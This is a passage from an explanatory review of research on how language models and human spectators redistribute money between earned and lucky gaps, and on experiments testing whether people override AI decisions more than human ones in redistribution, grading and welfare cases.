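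The figures depend on who the spectators are. Of the Mechanical Turk spectators, 10% left a gap caused by luck unchanged, compared with 29.4% of the representative American sample, although the starting gap was the same. Politics may explain part of the difference, since more than half of the Mechanical Turk spectators called themselves liberal. A reviewer who correctly guesses how Americans in general behave could still be wrong about the spectators in a particular experiment.

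### Language models as dividers

No published experiment appears to have given a range of language models the spectator's task of dividing money between people when some gaps were earned and others came from luck. Paoli's first study uses an AI for this task, but only to produce decisions for reviewers. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 have models share out goods, rate divisions, choose between applicants or bargain on their own behalf. These tasks typically depend on people's needs, preferences or status, not on whether anyone earned the money.

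In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared models with people on several standards of fairness, including equitability (everyone values their own share equally), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share), and a standard named after the philosopher John Rawls (the worst-off person is as well off as possible). The models' answers did not match human preferences. The models also failed to use money to even out the shares, for example by giving cash to someone who had received less valuable goods.

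Some models behaved very differently when Hosseini and Khanna had them pick from a menu instead of writing their own answer. An experimenter who offers an AI spectator a fixed list of divisions may therefore get different choices from one who asks how to divide 6 dollars, even though both could accurately describe their results as the model's choice of a fair division.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models tended to favour collective welfare over an equal distribution of benefits when told to be fair. This gives little guidance on how a model would divide a fixed 6 dollars, since every division has the same total. But it suggests that models and people might disagree most when redistribution reduces the total. In the costly version of the experiment by Almås and colleagues, an even split gave each worker 2 dollars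 and lost the other 2, so a model that gave priority to the total would leave the lucky worker with all 6. Yet 58.1% of the American spectators and 76.0% of the Norwegians split the money evenly, about the same as when redistribution was free.

This prediction is a guess, because nobody seems to have tested the models in that situation. The models' priorities also depended somewhat on how the prompt presented people's preferences.

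A short description of a character in the prompt can matter far more. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tests how models rate the fairness of allocations with no persona, a "generous" persona or a "selfish" one. Some allocations are proportional, meaning each person gets at least an equal share by their own valuation. The paper reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-14B rated all of these as fair with no persona, but only 3% with the selfish one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 100% as fair under both of those conditions, but only 82% with the generous persona.

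The models' fairness ratings also differed before they received any persona. Gemma-3-27B rated 35% of the proportional allocations as fair, compared with 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87% for DeepSeek-70B. So a reviewer who knows only that "an AI" divided the money has good reason to be unsure what rule it followed. Knowing which model it was would help, but she would also need to know its instructions.

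*Need or Reputation?* (2026) shows that a model's preferences can stay hidden until it has to choose between people. In a pilot study, models considered requests for scholarly resources one at a time and approved them all. When choosing between two requesters, larger models mostly favoured the person in greater need and used the requester's country as a clue to economic disadvantage. Two small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) favoured requesters from richer countries in the Global North, even when incomes were equal.

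A case handler who checked only single approvals would have seen nothing wrong with any of these models. Dividing 6 dollars between two workers makes the choice between them visible, because each extra dollar for one worker leaves the other with a dollar less.

Bargaining games are less informative about redistribution because the model is one of the players. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer. Its choices implied a stronger aversion to having more than the other player (0.54) than to having less (0.45), while people usually show the opposite. The game can't distinguish between a model that might also even out other people's money and one that might just be deferring to the other player.

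The newest models are largely missing from this evidence. *Fair Like Us?* appeared in September 2026, but the models it tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, were from earlier generations than the leading systems of that time. For the leading systems, there seem to be no published figures on how often they leave a 6–0 gap unchanged when it came from luck, even it out when it was earned, or change their answer when shown the same pair again. Consistency matters as much as the average, because a model that switches between 6–0 and 3–3 in identical cases is as hard for a reviewer to interpret as a group of people with different views of fairness.

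### A rule trained to win votes

An older experiment shows how an AI can divide money when trained to do so. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), researchers mostly from DeepMind had people play an investment game in groups of four. By chance, one player received 10 coins per round and the others usually received fewer. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A referee then decided how much of the fund each player got back.

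The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to find the redistribution rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on real people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The final rule paid players broadly according to the share of their endowment they contributed, so a player who put in 4 coins out of 4 got more credit than one who put in 4 out of 10. Anyone who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. In the terms of the spectator experiments, the rule rewarded something close to merit (a player's choice to contribute) and compensated for luck in the starting endowment.

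For comparison, Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for about an hour and paid them 2 pounds for every vote they won. A new group of 244 players then played one game under a human referee and another under the AI's rule, and 63.3% voted for the AI's rule. The human referees responded less to players' contributions than the rule did. They were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little credit for being generous with what they had.

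The players voted on referees labelled only "A" and "B" on screen, so the result reflects how they liked the payouts, not what they thought of AI. They also had their own money at stake, unlike spectators or reviewers. When endowments were most unequal, the rule was no more popular than a simpler formula that paid people in proportion to the fraction they contributed.

We can infer very little about a general chatbot from this result. DeepMind trained its rule only to win votes in this game, and the designers could plot the rule as a simple surface showing who gets what. A chatbot learns from a huge range of text and from people's ratings of its answers on many subjects. It has had no comparable training on the votes of people whose money it divides, and nobody can write down its redistribution rule in advance.

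### What people consider appropriate for a machine

A reviewer acts on her beliefs about AI, whether or not they are accurate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied beliefs about what other people find socially appropriate. In their first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample considered a player who divides £10 between himself and someone else. Half of them read that he decided himself, and the rest read that he had delegated the decision to a language model.

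Participants rated each of the eleven possible whole-pound splits on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They could earn a 50 pence bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, which rewarded them for guessing the shared norm, whatever their own opinion.

The even split got the highest rating in both groups, so people applied the same ideal to the human and the machine. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when they came from the machine. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratings were 0.20 lower for the even split and 0.21 lower when the other person got 4 pounds. These differences are modest, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale. The difference was smaller and less reliable for splits that gave the other person most of the money.

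Doubts about the outcome do not easily explain the lower rating for an even split, because participants could see that both people got 5 pounds. The lower rating looks more like the intrinsic aversion in the override rule. But the player in this game keeps part of the money, and he chose to hand the decision to a machine. Participants may have disapproved of him for delegating, which would not arise with an impartial AI spectator.

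The second experiment comes closer to an override. A representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They found it no more appropriate to reject low offers from a machine than from a person, which suggests that unfair machines don't especially offend people. Ratings differed only for generous offers, which gave the other player 6 dollars or more out of 10. People disapproved of rejecting these offers, but less so when they came from a machine.

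This is somewhat at odds with how people behave when they play the game themselves. As Niszczota and Antoniou note, earlier experiments found that people demand more from a language model than from a human and reject unfair offers from AI more often. Some of those rejections may therefore come from anger or distrust that players don't expect others to share. The rejections don't establish how people would oversee a redistributive decision, because a player who rejects an offer leaves both players with nothing, while a reviewer pays a small fee to correct how two strangers share their money.

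Participants found it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so, but they had reservations about machines deciding who gets what.

Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask how often people expect an AI to keep an inequality that came from luck or remove one that was earned. Someone might think it improper for an AI to divide money and still expect it to reward performance more reliably than a person would.

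## Paid overrides of human and AI redistribution: two experiments

Niszczota and Antoniou left open whether people expect an AI to reward performance more reliably than a person would. Damiano Paoli asked his participants about this, then let them pay to change divisions made by people and by an AI. He reports that they did not override the AI's divisions more often than people's. His second study, registered in August 2026, repeats the comparison but tells reviewers where each gap came from, which reviewers in the first study had to pay to find out.

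### How the first study worked

In *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*, Paoli planned two sessions, a week apart, with 300 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The group would match the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. In the first session, participants made their two decisions as spectators. The AI spectator, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, divided the earnings of the same pairs under the same instructions.

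Participants also gave their eight paid estimates of how likely each division was to have started from an earned gap. Paoli seems to have asked these questions in the first session, because he describes people answering them as spectators and returning to review a week later. If so, participants could not have adjusted their estimates to justify the choices they made as reviewers. But some may have changed their minds during the week, which would make the estimates a noisier measure of what they believed when they reviewed.

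In the second session, each participant reviewed all four divisions under both labels, making eight decisions in total. One of these, picked at random, took effect.

Half of the reviewers saw the AI's four divisions first, and the other half saw the human ones first. Paoli also varied the order of the belief questions, which gave four groups of 75. The order of the divisions matters because reviewers who start with the AI may then judge humans by the standard they applied to the AI. To avoid this, a researcher can compare only the first four decisions of the 150 reviewers who started with the AI and the 150 who started with humans. Comparing each reviewer's own answers under the two labels is more precise, but a reviewer who wants to look consistent may then hide a preference.

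Paoli originally named ChatGPT-5 as the AI spectator. He replaced it with GPT-4.1, an older model, in an update just before data collection was due to start, and gave no public reason. The change came too early for him to have chosen the model to suit the results. It also didn't change the reviewers' task, because they judged the same four divisions under the AI label whichever model had made them. The choice of model did affect how much some workers were paid and which beliefs about the AI were accurate.

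### Paying without changing anything

The main outcome in the first study is whether the reviewer paid the fee. The fee buys both information and the right to choose a new division, so some reviewers will pay and then change nothing. For example, a meritocrat might pay to check a human's 6–0 split. If the human spectators behaved like those in the merit primacy experiment, such a split reflected performance about 70% of the time, and in those cases she would leave it unchanged. Reviewers may therefore have paid much more often than they overrode a decision.

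Paoli's other main outcome is the change in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. For two people, it equals the gap between their amounts divided by twice their total. A 6–0 split therefore scores 6/12, or 0.50, while 5–1 scores 0.33, 4–2 scores 0.17 and 3–3 scores 0. If the reviewer doesn't pay, Paoli records a change of zero.

The table shows the average change in the index if a reviewer paid every time and then chose the division she considered fair, assuming Merit and Luck are equally likely behind each division.

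| Reviewer's fairness view | 6–0 | 5–1 | 4–2 | 3–3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Libertarian | 0 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Meritocrat | −0.25 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.25 | 0 |

The meritocrat in the last row corrects every error she finds, yet her average change is zero because she increases inequality as often as she reduces it. If meritocrats corrected the AI twice as often as they corrected people, the average change in the Gini index could still be the same for both. The measure shows whether reviewers made outcomes more or less equal, but judging how much unfairness they removed would require looking at each fairness view and division separately.

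### The reported result

Paoli presented his findings at a seminar on 27 March 2026. According to the abstract in the University of Bologna's *Seminar Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), participants did not step in more often when the decision came from an AI. Their choices depended on how unfair they expected the outcome to be if they left a division alone, not on whether a human or an AI had made it. In the AEA RCT Registry entry for his second study, Paoli adds that reviewers' beliefs about how the AI decides did not affect whether they stepped in.

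The claim that reviewers overrode the AI "no more often" than they overrode people would also be true if they overrode the AI less often, and Paoli has not published the two rates. It is also unclear which comparison the claim refers to. His power calculation for the first study used the comparison between groups, but the analysis plan is available only on request.

Two numbers from the first study are public because Paoli used them to plan the second. Reviewers paid to override in 32.6% of cases, or two to three times in eight decisions. An earlier abstract of *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* included the question of whether people are willing to accept someone else's redistributive decision at all, which the later abstract omits. The first study partly answers that question, since reviewers let about two out of three divisions stand at the price Paoli set.

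They must have considered many of those divisions at least partly unfair. An egalitarian or libertarian would consider three of the four divisions unfair, and a meritocrat who is unsure of the source would expect some unfairness in all four. Suppose the reviewers had the same mix of fairness views as the Americans in the study by Almås and colleagues, leaving out people who fit none of the three views. If they had paid whenever they suspected any unfairness, they would have paid in about 86% of cases. The reviewers evidently cared about fairness only up to a point, which is reasonable when correcting unfairness costs money.

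The other number, the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer, is 0.169. It would be 1 if some people always paid and the rest never did, and close to zero if one of a reviewer's decisions didn't help predict her others. A correlation this low rules out a simple split between people who like to intervene and people who don't. It is consistent with reviewers considering each division separately, but also with reviewers often clicking at random.

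### The missing estimate for fairness

Paoli reports, rather than only predicts, that expected fairness cost drove decisions, but has not published an estimate of how strongly overrides respond to that cost. The most useful figure would be how many percentage points the override rate rises for each extra dollar that a reviewer expects to end up with the wrong worker.

If the rate rose from 15% when she expected no unfairness to 60% when she expected 3 misplaced dollars, the slope would be 15 points per dollar, and fairness would explain a lot of the behaviour. If it rose from 30% to 36%, the slope would be only 2 points per dollar. With 2,400 decisions, even that slope could be statistically significant, but it would be hard to say that fairness drives people's decisions.

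Every reviewer saw all four divisions, so if egalitarians override 6–0 more often than 4–2, the difference between the divisions caused it. The effect of beliefs is harder to establish because Paoli measured beliefs but did not assign them. Reviewers who think the AI often leaves gaps caused by luck in place may also differ from the others in how much they care about strangers' pay or how carefully they read instructions.

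Measurement error could make the estimate too low. Paoli infers a reviewer's fairness view from just two decisions she made as a spectator. If he misclassifies a meritocrat as a libertarian, he will calculate an expected cost of zero at 6–0 when the real cost to her might be 1.50 dollars. Mistakes like this usually make the relationship between cost and overrides look weaker than it is.

### Why beliefs may not have mattered

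The results on cost and on beliefs look hard to reconcile. If expected fairness cost drives a meritocrat's decisions, her beliefs about the source should matter too.

Reviewers may have had similar beliefs about humans and the AI. If so, the label would not change expected costs, even for people who take their beliefs seriously. Such a result would show that reviewers had no difference in beliefs to act on, which is a weaker finding than that people ignore such differences.

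Another possibility is that egalitarians and libertarians account for most of the effect of cost. Their costs range from zero to 3 dollars across the four divisions, whatever they believe about the source. Together they make up 44.7% of the American sample of Almås and colleagues, compared with 37.5% for meritocrats. A meritocrat who puts the chance of Merit near one half may expect about the same unfairness from every division. Decisions in the whole group could therefore follow cost closely even if meritocrats did not use their beliefs.

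Alternatively, meritocrats may have formed beliefs but not used them when deciding whether to override. Someone could report a 40% chance that an AI's 6–0 split was earned, receive a bonus for accuracy, and a week later decide based on whether 6–0 looks too harsh. The override rule would then fail for meritocrats, but it might still describe people whose fairness view doesn't depend on the source.

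Paoli can test these explanations because he recorded each reviewer's eight estimates and two decisions as a spectator. The most informative comparison would be among meritocrats looking at 6–0. If paying was less common among those who thought Merit likely than among those who thought it unlikely, then beliefs affect oversight, and the absence of a black-box effect would mean that people saw the AI and human spectators as about equally predictable.

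Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, similarly distinguishes between aversion that comes from beliefs about an algorithm's ability and aversion that comes from disliking the choice of an algorithm. She tests this by asking participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions. Researchers can tell whether beliefs about ability are right by checking the answers to the objective questions. In redistribution, they can check only whether a reviewer correctly predicts what the AI does.

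An earlier experiment by Maria Bigoni and Paoli, summarised on Paoli's working papers page, also found that an AI label made no difference. Leaders in an online game sent their group a message written by a human or by ChatGPT, and followers knew which. Everyone did best if the whole group made a high effort, but a player lost out if she worked hard and others didn't. Both kinds of message were equally good at getting groups to coordinate, and followers had the same beliefs about what other players would do. The game involves no unfairness to correct, so the result is only weak evidence about overrides, but it makes it more plausible that the label could leave beliefs unchanged in the redistribution experiment too.

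Paoli concludes that human oversight of this kind of AI decision is unlikely to produce excessive scrutiny, but may also work less well when the AI is biased or mistaken. Both conclusions follow from his result if it holds outside the experiment. If an AI splits every gap evenly, its 3–3 splits don't show whether the gap was earned, so a meritocrat should expect 1.50 dollars of unfairness from each. She should expect only about 90 cents from each even split made by human spectators like those in the merit primacy experiment. If she ignores what she knows about how the AI decides, warning her that it disregards merit won't make her check its even splits more often.

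### The second study

The new design removes the need to guess. According to the registration, 600 workers do a task and form pairs, and one worker in each pair gets an extra $4. The spectators are 300 people, each paid a fixed $5, and 300 separate AI agents given the same instructions. Paoli does not name the model. Each spectator decides once for a Merit pair and once for a Luck pair, and can only leave the division at 4–0 or change it to 2–2.

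The same 300 people then become reviewers in the same session, and can pay 30 cents from their own earnings to switch a division. Each reviewer considers four cases under each label, one for each pairing of source and division. One of her ten decisions as spectator or reviewer counts for real. A short summary in the registration still mentions paying for additional information, but the detailed design leaves reviewers nothing more to find out, so the mention seems to be left over from the first study.

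Every fairness view now conflicts with exactly two of the four cases.

| Fairness view | Merit, 4–0 | Merit, 2–2 | Luck, 4–0 | Luck, 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Unfair | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Meritocrat | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Libertarian | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

A reviewer who always corrects an unfair division and never changes a fair one will therefore override 50% of the time, whichever of the three fairness views she holds. In the first study, such a reviewer's override rate depended on her view, so a difference in rates between two groups could mean that one contained more meritocrats. Here, a consistent reviewer overrides less than 50% of the time only if she decides some corrections aren't worth 30 cents. Switching moves 2 dollars, so she pays 15 cents for each dollar moved.

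The two fair cases also provide a check on careless answers. A meritocrat who pays to turn an earned 4–0 split into 2–2 makes the outcome worse by her own standard. If she does this to a human's decision, she probably clicked by mistake, misread the case, or doesn't hold the view that her choices as a spectator implied. The rate of such overrides under the human label therefore measures the noise. A higher rate under the AI label would suggest an aversion to AI decisions strong enough that people undo ones they agree with. Under the override rule, a more moderate aversion should raise overrides mainly in the two unfair cases.

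The strategy method presents all four cases equally often, although some occur more often than others in spectators' actual decisions. Suppose human spectators split 40% of earned gaps and leave 30% of lucky gaps alone, while every AI agent is perfectly meritocratic. A meritocratic reviewer who always corrects unfairness would then override 35% of actual human decisions and none of the AI's, even though she treats the two decision-makers alike. Paoli also plans to report override rates that weight each reviewer's answers by how often each case actually occurred. He will also report how much reviewers paid on average and how many pairs of workers ended up with an outcome the reviewer still considered unfair.

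A public agency planning its staffing would want the weighted rate, because it shows how many decisions overseers would change. The rate could be misleading as a test for aversion, because it mixes how the AI behaves with how people respond.

Paoli planned to finish the intervention by 12 September 2026, and the registration lists 1 March 2027 as the end of the trial. No results were public by December 2026.

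### How large an effect the studies could miss

Paoli used the two numbers from the first study to work out the minimum detectable effect of the second, the smallest true difference that it would find with a probability of 80%. The comparison between groups uses the first four decisions of each reviewer, which gives 600 decisions for the AI and 600 for humans. But four decisions by one person contain less information than four by different people, because some reviewers are more willing to pay than others. The design effect measures how much less:

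1 + (4 − 1) × 0.169 = 1.51

The 600 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 398 independent ones. At a base rate of 32.6%, a yes-or-no decision has a variance of 0.326 × 0.674, or about 0.22. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is the square root of 2 × 0.22/398, or 3.3 percentage points. A true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors for the usual 5% test to detect it 80% of the time, which gives Paoli's figure of 9.3 points.

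The comparison within each reviewer uses all eight decisions. Subtracting the rate under one label from the rate under the other cancels out a reviewer's general willingness to pay to intervene, which leaves 1 − 0.169, or 83%, of the variance. The correlation between a person's answers therefore makes this comparison slightly more precise, although it reduces precision in the comparison between groups. With 1,200 decisions under each label, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the minimum detectable effect to 4.9 points.

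If reviewers overrode 32.6% of human decisions, they would have to override 37.5% of the AI's decisions for the comparison within reviewers to detect the difference reliably, or 41.9% for the comparison between groups. A smaller difference would sometimes still produce a significant result. For example, the comparison within reviewers would detect a true difference of 3 points about 40% of the time.

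The first study must have had similar limits if all 300 people returned for the second session. Paoli stated its minimum detectable effect as 0.35 standard deviations for the comparison between groups. Given the override rate and correlation he later reported, that is about 10 percentage points in a reviewer's average over four decisions. A comparison within reviewers could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points.

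The null result in the first study is therefore good evidence against an aversion large enough to make people override an AI 50% more often than a human, but much weaker evidence that people treat the two alike. To establish that, Paoli would need to publish a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data. For example, if reviewers had overridden the AI 1 percentage point more often, the within-reviewer 95% interval would run from about −2.4 to 4.4 points. An agency could then decide whether 4 extra overrides per 100 decisions would be a problem.

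Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, and the study has much less power to detect them separately. Comparing the two labels for one division, such as 6–0, uses only one decision per reviewer under each label, so the minimum detectable effect within reviewers roughly doubles, to 9.8 points. It rises to about 16 points if the comparison includes only meritocrats and they make up 37.5% of reviewers. The study could easily miss a 12-point black-box effect among meritocrats who see 6–0, the group in which the theory predicts an effect.

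The second study has a similar problem, but it is easier to solve. If aversion affects only the two unfair cases, a true 8-point increase in those cases raises the average over all four by only 4 points. Paoli can avoid this by analysing the unfair cases separately. If reviewers correct about 65% of them and their answers are correlated as in the first study, the minimum detectable effect for those cases would be about 7 points. If the analysis used the average over all four cases, the increase in the unfair cases would have to be almost 10 points to be detectable.

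The figures for the second study also assume that the override rate stays at 32.6%, although the task has changed. Since only half of the cases are unfair, that rate means reviewers correct about 65% of the unfair ones. In the first study, reviewers paid in only about 38% of the cases where they probably expected some unfairness. They may well be more willing to pay when they know that the money will fix something. But if they still act on only 38% of the unfair cases, the overall rate will be 19%. The minimum detectable effect within reviewers would then fall to about 4.1 points, but that would be 22% of the override rate instead of 15%.

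### Which doubts the second study removes

The second study solves a problem in the first, where a single payment bought both information and the chance to change the division. A reviewer in the first study might pay because she wanted to change the division, because she needed to know whether she should, or because she was curious. Curiosity could hide some aversion to the AI, since a reviewer who was more curious about people's behavior than the AI's would pay to look into human decisions more often. In the second study, paying always changes the division and reveals nothing about its source, so curiosity gives people little reason to pay.

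With this solution, the second study can't test the black-box effect again. If it finds intrinsic aversion, the earlier result about uncertainty still stands. If it finds none, the case against intrinsic aversion will be stronger, but doubts about the black-box effect among meritocrats will remain. Real overseers often lack full information. For example, a caseworker who sees a benefit calculation may not know which facts about the claimant the system got wrong.

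Seeing both labels may also prompt people to be consistent. Someone who has just accepted a human's 4–0 split may feel she should accept the same split from an AI, or may guess that the experimenter is looking for bias. The comparison between groups avoids most of this because it uses only the decisions people make before they move on to the other label. In the first study, however, reviewers had already answered questions about both human and AI spectators, so they knew, even when making those first decisions, that Paoli was interested in the contrast. The second study's registration lists no belief questions. The problem therefore remains in the first study's comparison, which is the more precise of the two, but is probably smaller in the second's.

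Acting as a spectator before reviewing may also make the label matter less. A person who has evened out a gap caused by luck knows what she considers fair, and can apply the same answer as a reviewer without thinking about who made the decision. The first study left a week for this effect to fade, but in the second people review straight after deciding. The new timing should give a more accurate picture of each reviewer's fairness view and prevents dropout between sessions, but it also makes it easier for people to repeat their earlier choices. This may be realistic, since many real overseers have done the job they now supervise, though it would be less like an office where new staff see only the machine's output.

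The stakes are even smaller in the second study, where the money at issue falls from 6 dollars to 4. A low fee makes a mild dislike of AI easier to detect, because an aversion worth only a few cents can be enough for someone already close to paying the 30-cent fee. But some people may object to an AI dividing money only when someone's rent depends on it, and an experiment with 4 dollars can't detect that objection, whatever the fee. Participants are also anonymous and don't have to justify an override to a manager.

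Experiments on punishment give some support to the null result. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports on experiments with more than 6,000 people, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. However, people can punish a decision-maker without correcting the decision, and vice versa.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, and they may divide money differently. That would affect whether reviewers' beliefs were accurate and how often each division would occur in practice. It wouldn't affect how people responded to a given division with an AI label, unless the instructions named the model and people had opinions about it. However, a change in how people think of AI in general could make the result out of date. The second study took place almost a year after the first and also made the source of the gap known. If the results differ,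 Paoli won't be able to tell how much of the difference came from the new information and how much from a shift in attitudes.

Neither study can show how trained professionals behave. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them, so Paoli's null result may well be specific to ordinary people dividing small sums. By contrast, *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports a grading experiment in which the fairness gap was 22% larger among education experts who believed they were supervising an AI.

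## Oversight experiments in grading, welfare, hiring and lending

The grading experiment behind Parker's 22% figure is the closest match to Paoli's work outside redistribution, because it kept the decision the same and changed only who had supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that Greek teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they believed an AI had given it, whereas Paoli found that labelling a decision as an AI's or a person's made no difference. Most other oversight experiments don't label any decisions as a person's, so they can show how overseers treat an AI's output but not whether they would treat a person's the same way.

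### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 working teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher saw one student exercise in her own subject, with five answers and a list showing which were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which came from a colleague in 661 cases and from an algorithmic grading system in the other 678. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved.

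The mark of 5 was 3 points too low in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was therefore 8. It was 3 points too high in the lenient version, where only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The mark that might influence the teacher was the same in both versions, and so was the size of the error.

The grading fairness gap is the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who keeps a mark of 5 has a gap of 3, and one who enters 7 or 9 has a gap of 1.

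| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

Teachers therefore corrected less of the error when a harsh mark came from an AI. The estimated effects adjust for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics, and the 22% figure is the adjusted estimate of 0.300 as a share of the 1.384 gap. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is only 0.200, or 14%. Adjusting only for subject and county gives 0.264. All three estimates have the same sign, but adjustment changes their size more than one would hope in a randomised experiment.

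Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the grader was an AI than when it was a human. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, gets the direction right, but its title makes a result about harsh marks sound general. "Trust" is also the wrong word, because teachers rated the AI grader well below the human one, by as much as 2 points on a scale from −5 to 5. On the same scale, they averaged −1.03 when asked whether they would be willing to let AI grade and −1.33 when asked whether it would be ethical.

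The lenient result is much less precise. Its interval is over two and a half times as wide as the harsh one and includes +0.300, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Analysing both versions together, Goulas and colleagues report that the effect of the label differed significantly between them. The separate estimates are less conclusive. They differ by 0.41 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.96 if they are independent. Teachers fairly clearly deferred to harsh AI marks, but it is less clear that they didn't defer to lenient ones.

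Teachers also made large errors when the mark came from a colleague, and the label added modestly to those errors. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers given a colleague's mark ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on the harsh version and 1.9 on the lenient one. Silicon Canals, writing about the paper, suggests that teachers tend to push marks up, which brings the marks closer to a fair mark of 8 and further from a fair mark of 2.

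### How the teachers' result compares with Paoli's

The gap is measured in marks and Paoli's outcome is a yes-or-no decision, but we can roughly convert one to the other. If each teacher could only keep the 5 or correct it to 8, a gap of 1.384 would mean that 46% kept a colleague's mark, and an extra 0.300 would mean that 56% kept the AI's. In Paoli's terms, overseers would override the AI about 10 percentage points less often, with a wide interval of 3.5 to 16.5 points.

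Paoli's first study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between groups and about 5 points within reviewers, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one among teachers. He reports that reviewers' choices didn't depend on who had made the decision, so a 10-point drop seems unlikely.

Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Each teacher saw only one label, so she had no human mark to be consistent with, whereas Paoli's reviewers saw both labels. The teachers were also professionals doing something close to their job, while Paoli's reviewers were members of the public.

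Teachers gave up nothing by correcting a mark, and no student received the mark they entered. Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, however accurate the mark. Teachers who didn't care could keep the starting mark of 5 or change it just as easily, so the experiment measures their judgement more than their willingness to pay for a correction. The task falls between taking advice and overriding a decision, because teachers had to enter a mark of their own but started from somebody else's.

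### Why a harsh AI mark might survive

Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity makes an AI look competent. After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, such as the teacher's view of the grader's ability. For harsh marks, they attribute 0.218 of the 0.300 points to perceived ability and 0.143 to perceived responsibility. These add up to more than the whole effect because the ratings overlap and the researchers estimated each path separately.

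The evidence for the ability path is weaker than it looks. A mediation estimate multiplies the AI label's effect on the grader's perceived ability by how strongly higher perceived ability is associated with a wider gap. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label raised perceived ability for harsh marks. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, by a smaller margin for harsh marks.

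If teachers did rate the AI as less able, the product can be positive only if lower ratings of ability went with a wider gap. Teachers who thought poorly of the grader would then have made larger errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if teachers deferred to a machine they thought competent. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could in principle change the sign of the label's effect on ratings, but random assignment makes this unlikely.

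Goulas and colleagues call the analysis only suggestive, because teachers rated the grader after learning whether it was a colleague or an AI. Teachers also rated the grader after giving their own marks, and Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who had just left a 5 in place had a reason to rate the grader well.

It is also unclear why the previous grader's competence would have mattered to the teachers. The list of correct answers already gave them the fair mark, so a teacher who used it had no reason to care how good the grader was. The label could matter only if she thought the grader had noticed something the list left out, such as poor reasoning behind a correct answer, or if she was reluctant to overrule a machine even when she could see that it was wrong. The term *r* in the override rule would represent this added reluctance to go against a decision.

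The effect was statistically clear among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486). It was small and indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the effect differs between them.

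*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of checking, points in a similar direction. Its 2,784 participants compared figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports with the original tables, and accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect. Their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors, while people who favoured automation relied on the AI too much. All the figures came from an AI, so the sceptics may have been careful people who would have checked a colleague's figures just as thoroughly.

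### Welfare decisions and the overseer's politics

People who oversee welfare decisions may have strong views about who deserves help. Dores-Cruz and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, ran three experiments in which 5,798 people each made 20 decisions, for a total of 115,960. In cases that resembled real welfare allocation, an algorithm decided whether locals and immigrants should receive financial support, and participants had the final say on whether to approve or reject its decisions.

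The overseers did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them. Their political preferences affected which kind of error they made. Clearer instructions and pay for accuracy both helped, but the overseers still made more errors than the algorithm alone.

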